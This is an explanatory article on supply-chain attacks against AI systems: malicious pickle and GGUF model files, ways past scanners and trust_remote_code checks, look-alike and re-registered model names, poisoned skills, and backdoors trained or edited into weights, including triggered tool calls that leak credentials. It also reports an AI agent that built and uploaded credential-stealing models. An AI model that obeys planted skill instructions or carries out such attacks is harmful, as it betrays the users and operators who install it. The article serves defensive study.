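# Supply-chain attacks on AI model weights and software dependencies, and how they differ from attacks on agent skills

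## What an AI system takes from outside suppliers

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component obtained from someone else. The attacker either tampers with an existing component or publishes a harmful new one, which the victim then installs. In the best-known case, which did not involve AI, attackers entered the network of the software company SolarWinds and altered its Orion monitoring product before the company shipped it to customers, including government bodies and large corporations.

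AI systems have this problem too, and they add components that ordinary software does not have. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance issued in March 2026 by security agencies from eight countries, divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. Model weights, software packages and agent skills are the parts that a team can download for free from a public site, often from people it has never dealt with.

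Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights as files so that others can run it on their own machines. A dependency is a software package that a program installs and runs, and it often brings further packages with it. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act by running commands, opening files or calling other services. An agent skill is a folder that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. It contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and often scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025.

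### A support assistant built from three downloads

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customers' questions and books calls with its support staff. The company runs an open-weight language model on its own server, uses a Python library to send each request to either that model or a commercial one, and adds a calendar skill to find free slots.

The weights come from the Hugging Face Hub, which is a registry, or public site from which people download components by name. Hugging Face says the Hub hosts version-controlled folders of models, datasets and interactive applications. The uploader may be the laboratory that trained the model, or someone who modified it and posted a copy. The company downloads the files each time it sets up a server. If it requests the model's "main" branch, it gets whatever version the uploader has there at the time, so two servers set up a month apart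 can end up with different files.

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file produces a different string, so the hash identifies the exact version. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes download software that stores each file under its hash and records which exact version "main" pointed to. The model's weights have no access of their own, but the program that loads them runs with the server's permissions. Every customer message passes through the weights, and their output determines which action the assistant takes next.

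LiteLLM's *Getting Started* describes a real routing library. LiteLLM gives a program a single way to call more than 100 language models, whether from a provider such as OpenAI or on a local machine, and it can retry a failed request elsewhere. Its suppliers are an open-source project and the maintainers of every package the library needs. The project also publishes an edition with fewer mandatory dependencies, which suggests that the full list is long. The company's build process downloads the library from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, each time it rebuilds the assistant. It takes the newest permitted version unless someone has pinned the library, meaning fixed it to one exact version, ideally by the hash of its contents.

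The library runs as ordinary code inside the assistant. It can read every question and answer, and the keys the company uses to access commercial models on its own account. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at Tencent, that compromising a widely used gateway library can put malicious code "into the path of every request".

The calendar skill comes from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. The registry's documentation, *ClawHub*, uses a search for "calendar" as its first example. As of May 2026, anyone could publish there with an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ClawHub scans uploads and labels the results, but OpenClaw tells users that a "Pass" does not replace their own judgment. The company installs the skill with one command, and the agent loads it in its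 next session. Another command updates every installed skill.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub's skills as "markdown-driven packages with broad local system access". (Markdown is a simple way of formatting plain text.) A skill that books calls needs little more than a calendar. But unless the company using the skill restricts it, the skill has the same access as the agent, which may include files, the network and the ability to run commands.

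These suppliers can overlap. For example, LiteLLM's documentation offers a skill that a coding agent can use to install the gateway, write its configuration and keys, and start it. A team that uses this skill gets the LiteLLM package through a skill.

### Carrier, interpreter and timing

Official definitions of a supply-chain attack tend to be narrower than the one above. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, describes an intruder who breaks into a software vendor's network and alters the product before it ships. ENISA (2021), the European Union's agency, requires at least two attacks, one on a supplier and then one on the supplier's customer, so it excluded three cases in which people uploaded malicious packages to the RubyGems and npm registries without compromising an existing package or the registry itself. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses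 "supply chain attacker" more narrowly still, for someone who poisons an indirect dependency of a skill but leaves the skill itself unchanged.

ENISA used a strict definition because it was counting incidents, and a looser one would have made the count less reliable. For AI components, requiring an attack on a supplier excludes too much. If a stranger publishes a harmful calendar skill from a new account, the stranger is the supplier, so the incident doesn't meet the definition, but the company that installs the skill is no better off.

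The broad definition does not specify how a component causes harm. For any given component, that depends on what carries the payload (the part that does the harm), what interprets the payload (turns it into action), and when the payload takes effect.

| Component | What carries the payload | What interprets it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file with added code | Code packed in with the model | The program that loads the file | On loading |
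| Weights file with altered numbers | The numbers | The model's own arithmetic | On every input, or only on inputs that contain a trigger |
| Package | Program code | A language runtime, such as Python's | On installation, on start-up or on a later call |
| Skill: instructions | Text in SKILL.md or a linked file | The language model | Once the agent puts the text in front of the model |
| Skill: scripts | Program code | A language runtime | When the agent runs the script |

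A weights file appears twice because some file formats can run code when a program opens them, and the numbers in the file can separately do harm if they contain a backdoor. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NCSC New Zealand's guidance describes a hybrid, malware that hides segments of ordinary code among a model's weights. The model's arithmetic does not execute these segments, so some other code has to collect and run them. This example shows why the carrier and the interpreter need separate questions.

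Skills are designed to be carried out by a language model, a language runtime, or both. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as four things: a condition for when it applies, a policy that determines the agent's next action from what it has seen and done so far, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent or other software can call it. The policy can be written instructions, program code, a learned controller or a mixture. The paper defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and no such policy inside it. An attacker who writes a skill therefore writes the policy and chooses whether a language model or a language runtime carries it out. The attacker also writes the description the agent uses to judge whether the skill fits a task.

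Malicious instructions in plain language are less dependable than malicious code. A Python runtime executes the same line in the same way every time, but a language model may follow an instruction, ignore it or question it, depending on the model and the rest of the conversation. Plain-language instructions are also harder to detect, because a scanner that looks for malicious code has no code to match. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a study of how agents respond to malicious skill files, gives the example of a skill with sensible advice on organising Python projects. The attacker has added one item to its numbered guidelines that tells the agent to encrypt the user's files, send passwords to an outside server and delete the originals.

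These attacks also vary in when they take effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks on agents by whether they unfold within one call to the model, within one session, or across sessions through the agent's stored memory. A fourth class covers attacks that do not fit this scale, including payloads in the weights that wait for a trigger. In the support assistant, a malicious package might act within seconds of installation, and a log could show an odd network connection at that point. Malicious instructions in the calendar skill might do nothing until the first customer asks for an appointment. A backdoored model could answer customers correctly for months, and testers who do not know the trigger would have little reason to suspect it.

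### Theft, honest bugs and hostile emails

Stealing weights means copying them unchanged, which harms the developer who wanted to keep them secret, while tampering alters them and harms whoever runs them. Theft of the open-weight model is not a risk to the company in the example, since anyone can download the same files, but an altered copy is. If the company trained the model further on its own support records, it would also have weights worth stealing. One weakness can allow both attacks. Yang and colleagues note that a model server without authentication lets an attacker "exfiltrate or poison models". Encryption and access controls protect private files from theft, but they do not help a downloader judge whether a public file is the one its developer made.

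A component can also be dangerous because it contains an honest mistake that attackers exploit. ENISA sensibly does not count such cases as supply-chain attacks. Its example is Centreon, a monitoring tool. Attackers spent three years breaking into organisations that ran outdated copies of it, but the flaws were unintentional and the attackers never compromised the company that makes it. It can take time to tell whether a flaw was planted deliberately, since ENISA also mentions flaws that people first thought were planted and later recognised as errors.

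NCSC New Zealand's guidance gives examples of both vulnerable and compromised AI software. Several major AI frameworks contained critical vulnerabilities, some of which could let an attacker run code remotely. In 2024, a compromise of a published AI library led its users to install cryptocurrency-mining malware. An attacker has to find a vulnerable framework and exploit it on each victim's system, whereas the mining malware came with the download. A team with a vulnerable library should move to the repaired release as soon as it can, but a team that installs every new release immediately will be among the first to install a malicious one.

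Prompt injection can be part of a supply-chain attack, but it can also occur without one. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the words of NCSC New Zealand's guidance, the model "mistakes part of the data as an instruction". Suppose an email to the support desk contains a sentence telling the assistant to send out the staff calendar, and the assistant does so. This is prompt injection but not a supply-chain attack, because the weights, the library and the skill are unaltered and the company installed nothing from the sender. If the same sentence were in the calendar skill's SKILL.md, it would be both prompt injection and a supply-chain attack.

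Published classifications do not always separate hostile text that is part of an installed component from hostile text that the component passes along. The prompt-injection class in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* covers hostile text in a skill's metadata, in configuration templates and in the values that tools return. Returned values can fall into either category. For example, a legitimate calendar skill may fetch a meeting invitation whose title an outsider wrote to mislead the assistant, in which case the skill only passes the text along. The two can be distinguished by whether the attacker's text came as part of something the company chose to install.

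A company's defenses against malicious instructions depend on whether they arrive in an email or a skill. An email arrives while the assistant is running, usually with nobody watching. A skill sits in a folder before its first use, so someone can read it, compare its hash with that of an approved version, or reject it. However, skills are harder to defend against in another way. The company can tell its assistant to ignore any commands in customers' emails, but it cannot do the same for skills, because a skill consists of instructions the assistant is supposed to follow.

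## Malicious code in model files and model repositories

A download of model weights can carry malicious code, even though weights are only numbers and look less like software than the support assistant's other two downloads. For years, developers mostly shared models in a file format that is also a small program, and many popular models still use it. Even when the weights are clean, the rest of the model's repository (the folder that Hugging Face serves under the model's name) can contain scripts and settings that run code.

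### How loading a pickle file runs code

In memory, a trained model is a set of Python objects, mostly large arrays of numbers called tensors. To share the model, a developer writes these objects to a file, and the recipient's program rebuilds them. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can store almost any object because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains how loading a pickle file can run code. A pickle file is a sequence of instruction codes, which the loader carries out in order. The loader keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the newest item first. Some codes put a number or text on the stack, and others put a Python function there, which the loader looks up by name. The REDUCE code then takes a function and its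 arguments off the stack and calls the function. The loader continues until it reaches a STOP code.

Legitimate model files use the same mechanism. A file may, for instance, call a function that creates an empty dictionary and then fill the dictionary with tensors. However, Python's standard loader does not restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The loader runs the command with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the model has processed any input. If the attacker leaves the rest of the file intact, the model then works normally.

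PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, saves models as compressed pickle files. Joblib and dill, two other Python tools for saving objects, also build on pickle and have the same weakness.

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in early 2024 by the software security company JFrog, reports around 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Most were PyTorch files, followed by models for Keras, another neural-network library. One PyTorch model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake secrets to the attacker's server, but the attacker sent no commands before the connection ended a day later.

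JFrog says its count of roughly 100 includes only models with "real, harmful payloads", but it adds in the same post that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters who wanted to show that code would run. JFrog later put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10, according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a copy of an Ars Technica article. Ten is the better estimate of hostile use in 2024, but the larger number is still informative because Hugging Face's checks had missed all of the roughly 100 files.

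Pickle files remain common. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 21% were available only as pickle files. These pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, and together they had more than 400 million downloads a month. Monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising.

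### What restricted loading and safetensors change

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has used a restricted loader by default. This loader still carries out pickle instructions, but it can use only the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary collections of tensors and a few basic types, and it cannot import anything while reading the file. If a file names a function that runs operating-system commands, the loader stops with an error.

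PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers' announcement of the new default, illustrates the danger with a case at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. An intern there sabotaged training on a large computing cluster, partly by inserting code into checkpoints (saved copies of a model). The files came from inside the company, so a rule to load only colleagues' files would not have blocked them.

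Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models. In *PickleBall*'s tests, it refused 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models because they used functions outside the permitted set. Users can add to that set or turn the restriction off, and some popular model providers, such as Ultralytics, tell them to turn it off. An attacker can put the same instruction on a model's page, where it will look routine.

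The restricted loader has also had flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one through which a specially made checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. The common advice to use PyTorch 2.6 or later, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) repeated in November, therefore sets the minimum too low.

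Hugging Face's safetensors format goes further and removes the instructions altogether. A safetensors file contains only a header that describes each tensor, followed by the tensors' values, so the loader has nothing to execute. The loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so an attacker cannot append a program to the end. The format does not prevent the values themselves from producing harmful behaviour.

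Converting a model to safetensors can itself be risky, because the converter has to load the old pickle file first. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), developers who switched between September 2022 and November 2023 mostly relied on Hugging Face's automatic conversion service. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack that service, because it used PyTorch's loader, which was then unrestricted, to open the files it was converting. Developers often leave the pickle file in the repository after conversion so that older programs still work. A team that sees a safetensors file on a model's page should therefore check which file its software loads.

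Other formats fall between pickle and safetensors in risk. Keras models can include a Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary Python function. In older versions of Keras, loading such a model could run an attacker's function. Versions above 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define the function, though Casey and colleagues note that an attacker can supply that program too. They also class ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as unsafe. Their ONNX attack is weaker than the pickle one because it hides a command in the file's metadata, which the victim or a separate script must then extract and run.

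GGUF, the usual format for running language models on personal computers, has a different weakness. Its loaders read the tensors listed in the header and ignore anything after the last one, so an attacker can attach a program to the end of the file. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two of the five had a Windows remote-control program attached. Loading the model does not start that program, so the attacker also had to get users to run a command that would extract and start it. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, although the article's title refers to "victims".

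### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face scans uploaded files. When JFrog looked at the system in 2024, Hugging Face put a warning on unsafe pickle files but still let users download them. One of its scanners, PickleScan, works largely by checking the functions named in a pickle file against a blocklist of dangerous ones and raising a warning if any match.

A blocklist cannot cover every function that might do harm. Python has many ways to run a command, and PyPI hosts more than a hundred packages that offer others. Whenever a researcher or an attacker finds an unlisted function that can run commands, the scanner's developers have to add it to the list, and until they do, files that use it pass the scan.

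Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the loader. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two Hugging Face models that exploited such a difference and named the technique nullifAI. It reported the models on 20 January 2025, Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, and the case became public in February. Each model had a reverse shell near the start of its pickle data and a fault further on. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so the fault produced an error and no warning. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so it had already run the payload by the time it reached the fault.

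ReversingLabs confirmed this by making a harmless file that wrote a line of text to the disk before the loader crashed. Hugging Face then changed PickleScan to look for threats in broken files as well. The two models were probably a proof of concept, as ReversingLabs concluded. They did not imitate any well-known model, and they were compressed in a format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

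Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report the newest measurements in *ShadowPickle*. They inserted malicious code into 1,000 popular text-generation models with each of three new techniques, then ran five tools on the resulting 3,000 malicious files and on 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
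| PickleScan | Blocklist | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions, plus analysis of how data moves through the file | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of permitted functions, enforced during loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

The researchers designed these files to get past scanners, so PickleScan and ModelScan may still catch ordinary malware despite their zeros here. PickleScan caught all five files in an older evasive set, which hid one pickle inside another, but only 7 of 57 files that misused functions in common libraries. Its true false-alarm rate is probably higher than reported, because the researchers chose their harmless models partly by checking that Hugging Face's own scanners, including its version of PickleScan, had not flagged them.

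Fickling detected every malicious model, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so a team using it would soon learn to ignore its warnings. ModelTracer gave the best balance between detection and false alarms. However, it has to load each model to observe it, which takes more computing power and requires an isolated machine. A payload that recognizes the test environment can also avoid detection by not running its malicious code there.

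The restricted loader blocked every file made with two of the three techniques, which work only if the victim turns the restriction off, but it let through 961 of 1,000 files made with the third. The third technique substitutes an altered copy of a Python component that the loader trusts, so the victim must first install a package from the attacker. That package already puts malicious software on the machine, and the model file only triggers it. A user who kept the restriction on and ignored any instructions on a model page to install software would have been safe from all three techniques. Such instructions are fairly rare, at least for popular models. Pradhan and colleagues found a list of packages to install in only 31 of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories.

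They also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, which combines a blocklist with a list of permitted functions, marked the examples of the first two techniques as suspicious, but the example with the altered component passed all five of the site's scanners.

### Code beside the weights

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code for its architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses them. For common architectures, a loading library such as Hugging Face's Transformers includes that code. For a new architecture, the repository can include its own Python files, and a settings file named config.json specifies where they are. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. Doing so means running a stranger's code, even if the weights are in a safe format.

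ThreatRoundup describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered on 24 November 2026, in which an AI agent built fake models and uploaded them to Hugging Face with loader code that stole passwords and keys. The first model also contained malicious pickle files. The second had no weights, so scanners that look for malicious pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The only secrets known to have leaked were the agent's own, which leaked when it tested the first model on the machine it was running on.

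Leaving trust_remote_code off has not always stopped a model repository from running code. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. The library copied every entry in config.json into its internal settings, including one that was meant only for internal use. That setting could name another Hugging Face repository, and the library would download and run code from it without checking trust_remote_code. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026.

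The attack needed both a vulnerable version and an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over roughly six months, but this overstates the exposure because kernels had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Many of the kernels downloads would have gone to GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable data and keys.

Researchers found other ways around the option in 2026. In one, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) records, Transformers read the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded config.json and let it override the user's refusal. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three more vulnerabilities in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. There the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so a repository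 could pass the check and still have its code run. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026. (The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems went through dataset processing instead.)

All these flaws let a file that looks like data control what code runs. Updating the libraries fixes the known flaws, but a team that loads unfamiliar models should also load them on a machine with no sensitive keys and little network access.

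The most widely reported case of 2026 required no software flaw. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation that HiddenLayer identified on 7 May. The fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script, either start.bat or loader.py.

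The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. On Linux and macOS, the step failed without any message.

No step in the attack HiddenLayer describes reads a weights file, so neither safetensors nor PyTorch's restricted loader could have prevented the theft, and a scanner that checked only model files would have found nothing. The attacker could also change the command on the text-sharing site without changing the repository, so comparing the repository's files from one day to the next would not have revealed the change. Anyone who read the script closely, however, could have seen that it downloaded and ran a command.

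The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The downloads are better evidence that an attacker can fake popularity, though Pluto Security cites them as evidence of how far a clumsy attack can spread. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

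### Look-alike and re-registered names

The fake Privacy Filter worked because its name was close to the real one. A Hugging Face model's name has two parts, the account and the model. OpenAI's model was openai/privacy-filter and the fake was Open-OSS/privacy-filter, so a user who looked only at the second part would have seen no difference. This imitation is called typosquatting. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes a variant in which attackers register the names of well-known organisations, or very similar names, and publish models while posing as those organisations.

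HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories under another account. The account had uploaded them two weeks before the fake Privacy Filter appeared, under names that borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

Some files uploaded as models contain no model. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a fake copy of Qwen2, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fake was a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. A real language model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so the size alone should have raised suspicion. People or automated systems had downloaded the file 108 times in three days. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no issue, and the rest had not yet run. By October, Pluto Security had found look-alike models on a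 mass scale, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The article reported that one of the most popular contained no neural network, and that some users who thought they were starting Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for the attacker.

A correctly spelled model name can still be unsafe if someone else now controls the account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), research for Unit 42, showed how this can happen. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name, create a model with the same name as an old one and upload different files. Programs that still request the old name will receive the new files.

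Whether anyone notices depends on what happened to the original model. If it was deleted along with the account, programs that request it fail, and someone will probably investigate. But an organisation that merges with another may transfer its models to the new owner before closing its account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so those programs keep working. If an attacker registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirection stops and the programs download the attacker's version, without interruption or any change to their code.

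Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. Both listed models whose accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model with a reverse shell and deployed it, which gave them access to the environment that ran the model. On Vertex AI, this was an isolated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

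The same weakness exists wherever a program requests a model by name alone, and Saraf and Balassiano found such names written into thousands of open-source projects. The support assistant would also be exposed if it requested the model's "main" branch. If the company instead pinned the model to the exact revision it had tested, a download from a recreated repository would fail because the repository would not contain that revision. Pinning does not show whether the copy the company first tested was genuine, but the company could check that using the developer's signature, if there is one.

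## Harmful behaviour trained into model weights

A model can come from the right account, in the safetensors format, at the exact revision the company tested, and still misbehave because someone altered its weights. The harm appears in what the model writes or does when it receives a particular input.

### What makes a model backdoored

A backdoor combines a rule that determines which inputs are triggers with the behaviour the attacker wants on those inputs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, writes the rule as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen output on triggers and behaves like a clean model on all other inputs.

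Two error rates measure how well the backdoor works. The first, ε₁, is the share of triggers on which the model fails to give the attacker's output. The second, ε₀, is the share of ordinary inputs on which it gives that output anyway. The attacker needs both to be low. A model that gave the attacker's output on every input would have an ε₁ of zero, but the first person to test it would reject it.

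The trigger can be an odd string that only the attacker would type, or it can be an ordinary detail about the user. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents whose standing instructions include the user's location and network address. One of its triggers is the location Reykjavik, and another is a range of network addresses. If the support assistant had a backdoor like this, a customer in Reykjavik could set it off without the attacker doing anything more.

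### Poisoned data, malicious fine-tuning and direct editing

An attacker who cannot modify a model directly may still be able to tamper with its training data, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as training sets grow.

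Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

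The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

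Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a more complicated one, such as misusing an agent's tools, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They say that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

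Attackers can also poison the training data for agents. Developers often fine-tune agents on recordings of other agents at work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker plants triggers in the environment where those other agents work, such as a website, and the developer then records the resulting bad behaviour. Mainstream safety tools classed every poisoned recording as benign.

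Poisoning a model directly is simpler. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on examples of their choice and upload the result under a plausible name. Priyadarshini reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (July 2026) that a security researcher had poisoned a model in about an hour for under $100. The attacker has no data filters to get past and can keep training until the backdoor works.

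An attacker can also change the weights without any training. An early example is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security demonstrated in July 2023. Mithril edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, using ROME, a published technique that changes a single fact by adjusting the weights in one layer. The edited model had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the first man on the Moon got the false answer Yuri Gagarin. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". On ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, which showed that a standard benchmark can miss a targeted edit.

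Direct editing has since become much more dangerous. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) describes a method called Lazarus that makes an agent run an attacker's command. Lazarus looks for dormant neurons, which are units in the model's last processing block that are almost inactive on normal inputs. It rewrites each one to push the model towards one of the command's tokens (words or pieces of words). When the trigger appears, the first edited neuron makes the model write the first token. The model then reads that token as part of its input, which activates the next neuron, and so on until the command is complete.

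Editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons was enough to make one 8-billion-parameter agent model produce the command in 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary ones. The researchers describe two larger models as "equally vulnerable", but their figures for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, are lower, at 51% with the same small set of examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the core technique on its own in February 2026.

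Safetensors offers no protection against any of these methods, because a backdoored model's numbers are as valid as any others.

### Backdoors in agents that use tools

PoisonGPT could only give a wrong answer, whereas a backdoored agent can act through tool calls. These are short structured messages that name a tool and the values to use, such as a calendar function and a date. The software around the model checks that the message has the right form and then carries it out. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoors whose output is a correctly formed tool call. The software processes it like any legitimate call, because it checks the values' types and not the reason for the call.

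*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises an attack called SilentCall. Its creators trained agents to behave correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents made the tool call the user needed and added a second one that sent out the user's credentials. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The visible reply never mentioned the extra call, and standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal the behaviour.

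In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a topic triggers the harmful behaviour, rather than a date or a string. Each training example contains a question on that topic, tool calls that collect what the agent remembers about the user, an outgoing request disguised as a web search, and a helpful answer. The researchers varied the wording so that the model would learn the topic rather than a particular phrase. When a user asks about the topic, the agent leaks their private data while giving them good advice.

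Coding agents are an obvious target because they already have permission to run commands. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in their report *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code.

Tool use also makes harmful behaviour easier to detect, because a call that sends credentials to an unknown server leaves a record outside the model, while a false statement about the Moon landing looks like any other sentence. SilentCall's creators found that it could be caught by monitoring tool calls while the agent ran, by sampling the model's answers with more randomness than usual, or by checking the statistical distribution of its weights. The support company could also block the assistant from contacting any address it does not need, which would stop the theft even if nobody ever identified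 the trigger.

### Why random testing rarely finds a trigger

Suppose the company tests its model on random prompts before using it, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that at least one of n independent prompts contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single prompt does. For 100,000 prompts, this is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The company would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

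Even this calculation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that someone will notice a wrong answer to the triggered prompt, which is easy if the answer is gibberish but hard if it is a program with a subtle flaw. It also assumes that the trigger can occur in testing. If a backdoor is triggered by the year 2028, tests with today's date will never set it off, though a tester who changes the date might.

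However, many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger phrase often works, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones could also produce the harmful behaviour. If inexact triggers made activation ten times as common in the example above, 100,000 tests would have about a 63% chance of finding the backdoor.

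Defenders can't rely on finding the harmful behaviour by testing phrases that resemble the trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned seldom reacted to such phrases. An attacker can also include them in the training data and teach the model to ignore them.

### Scanners for unknown triggers

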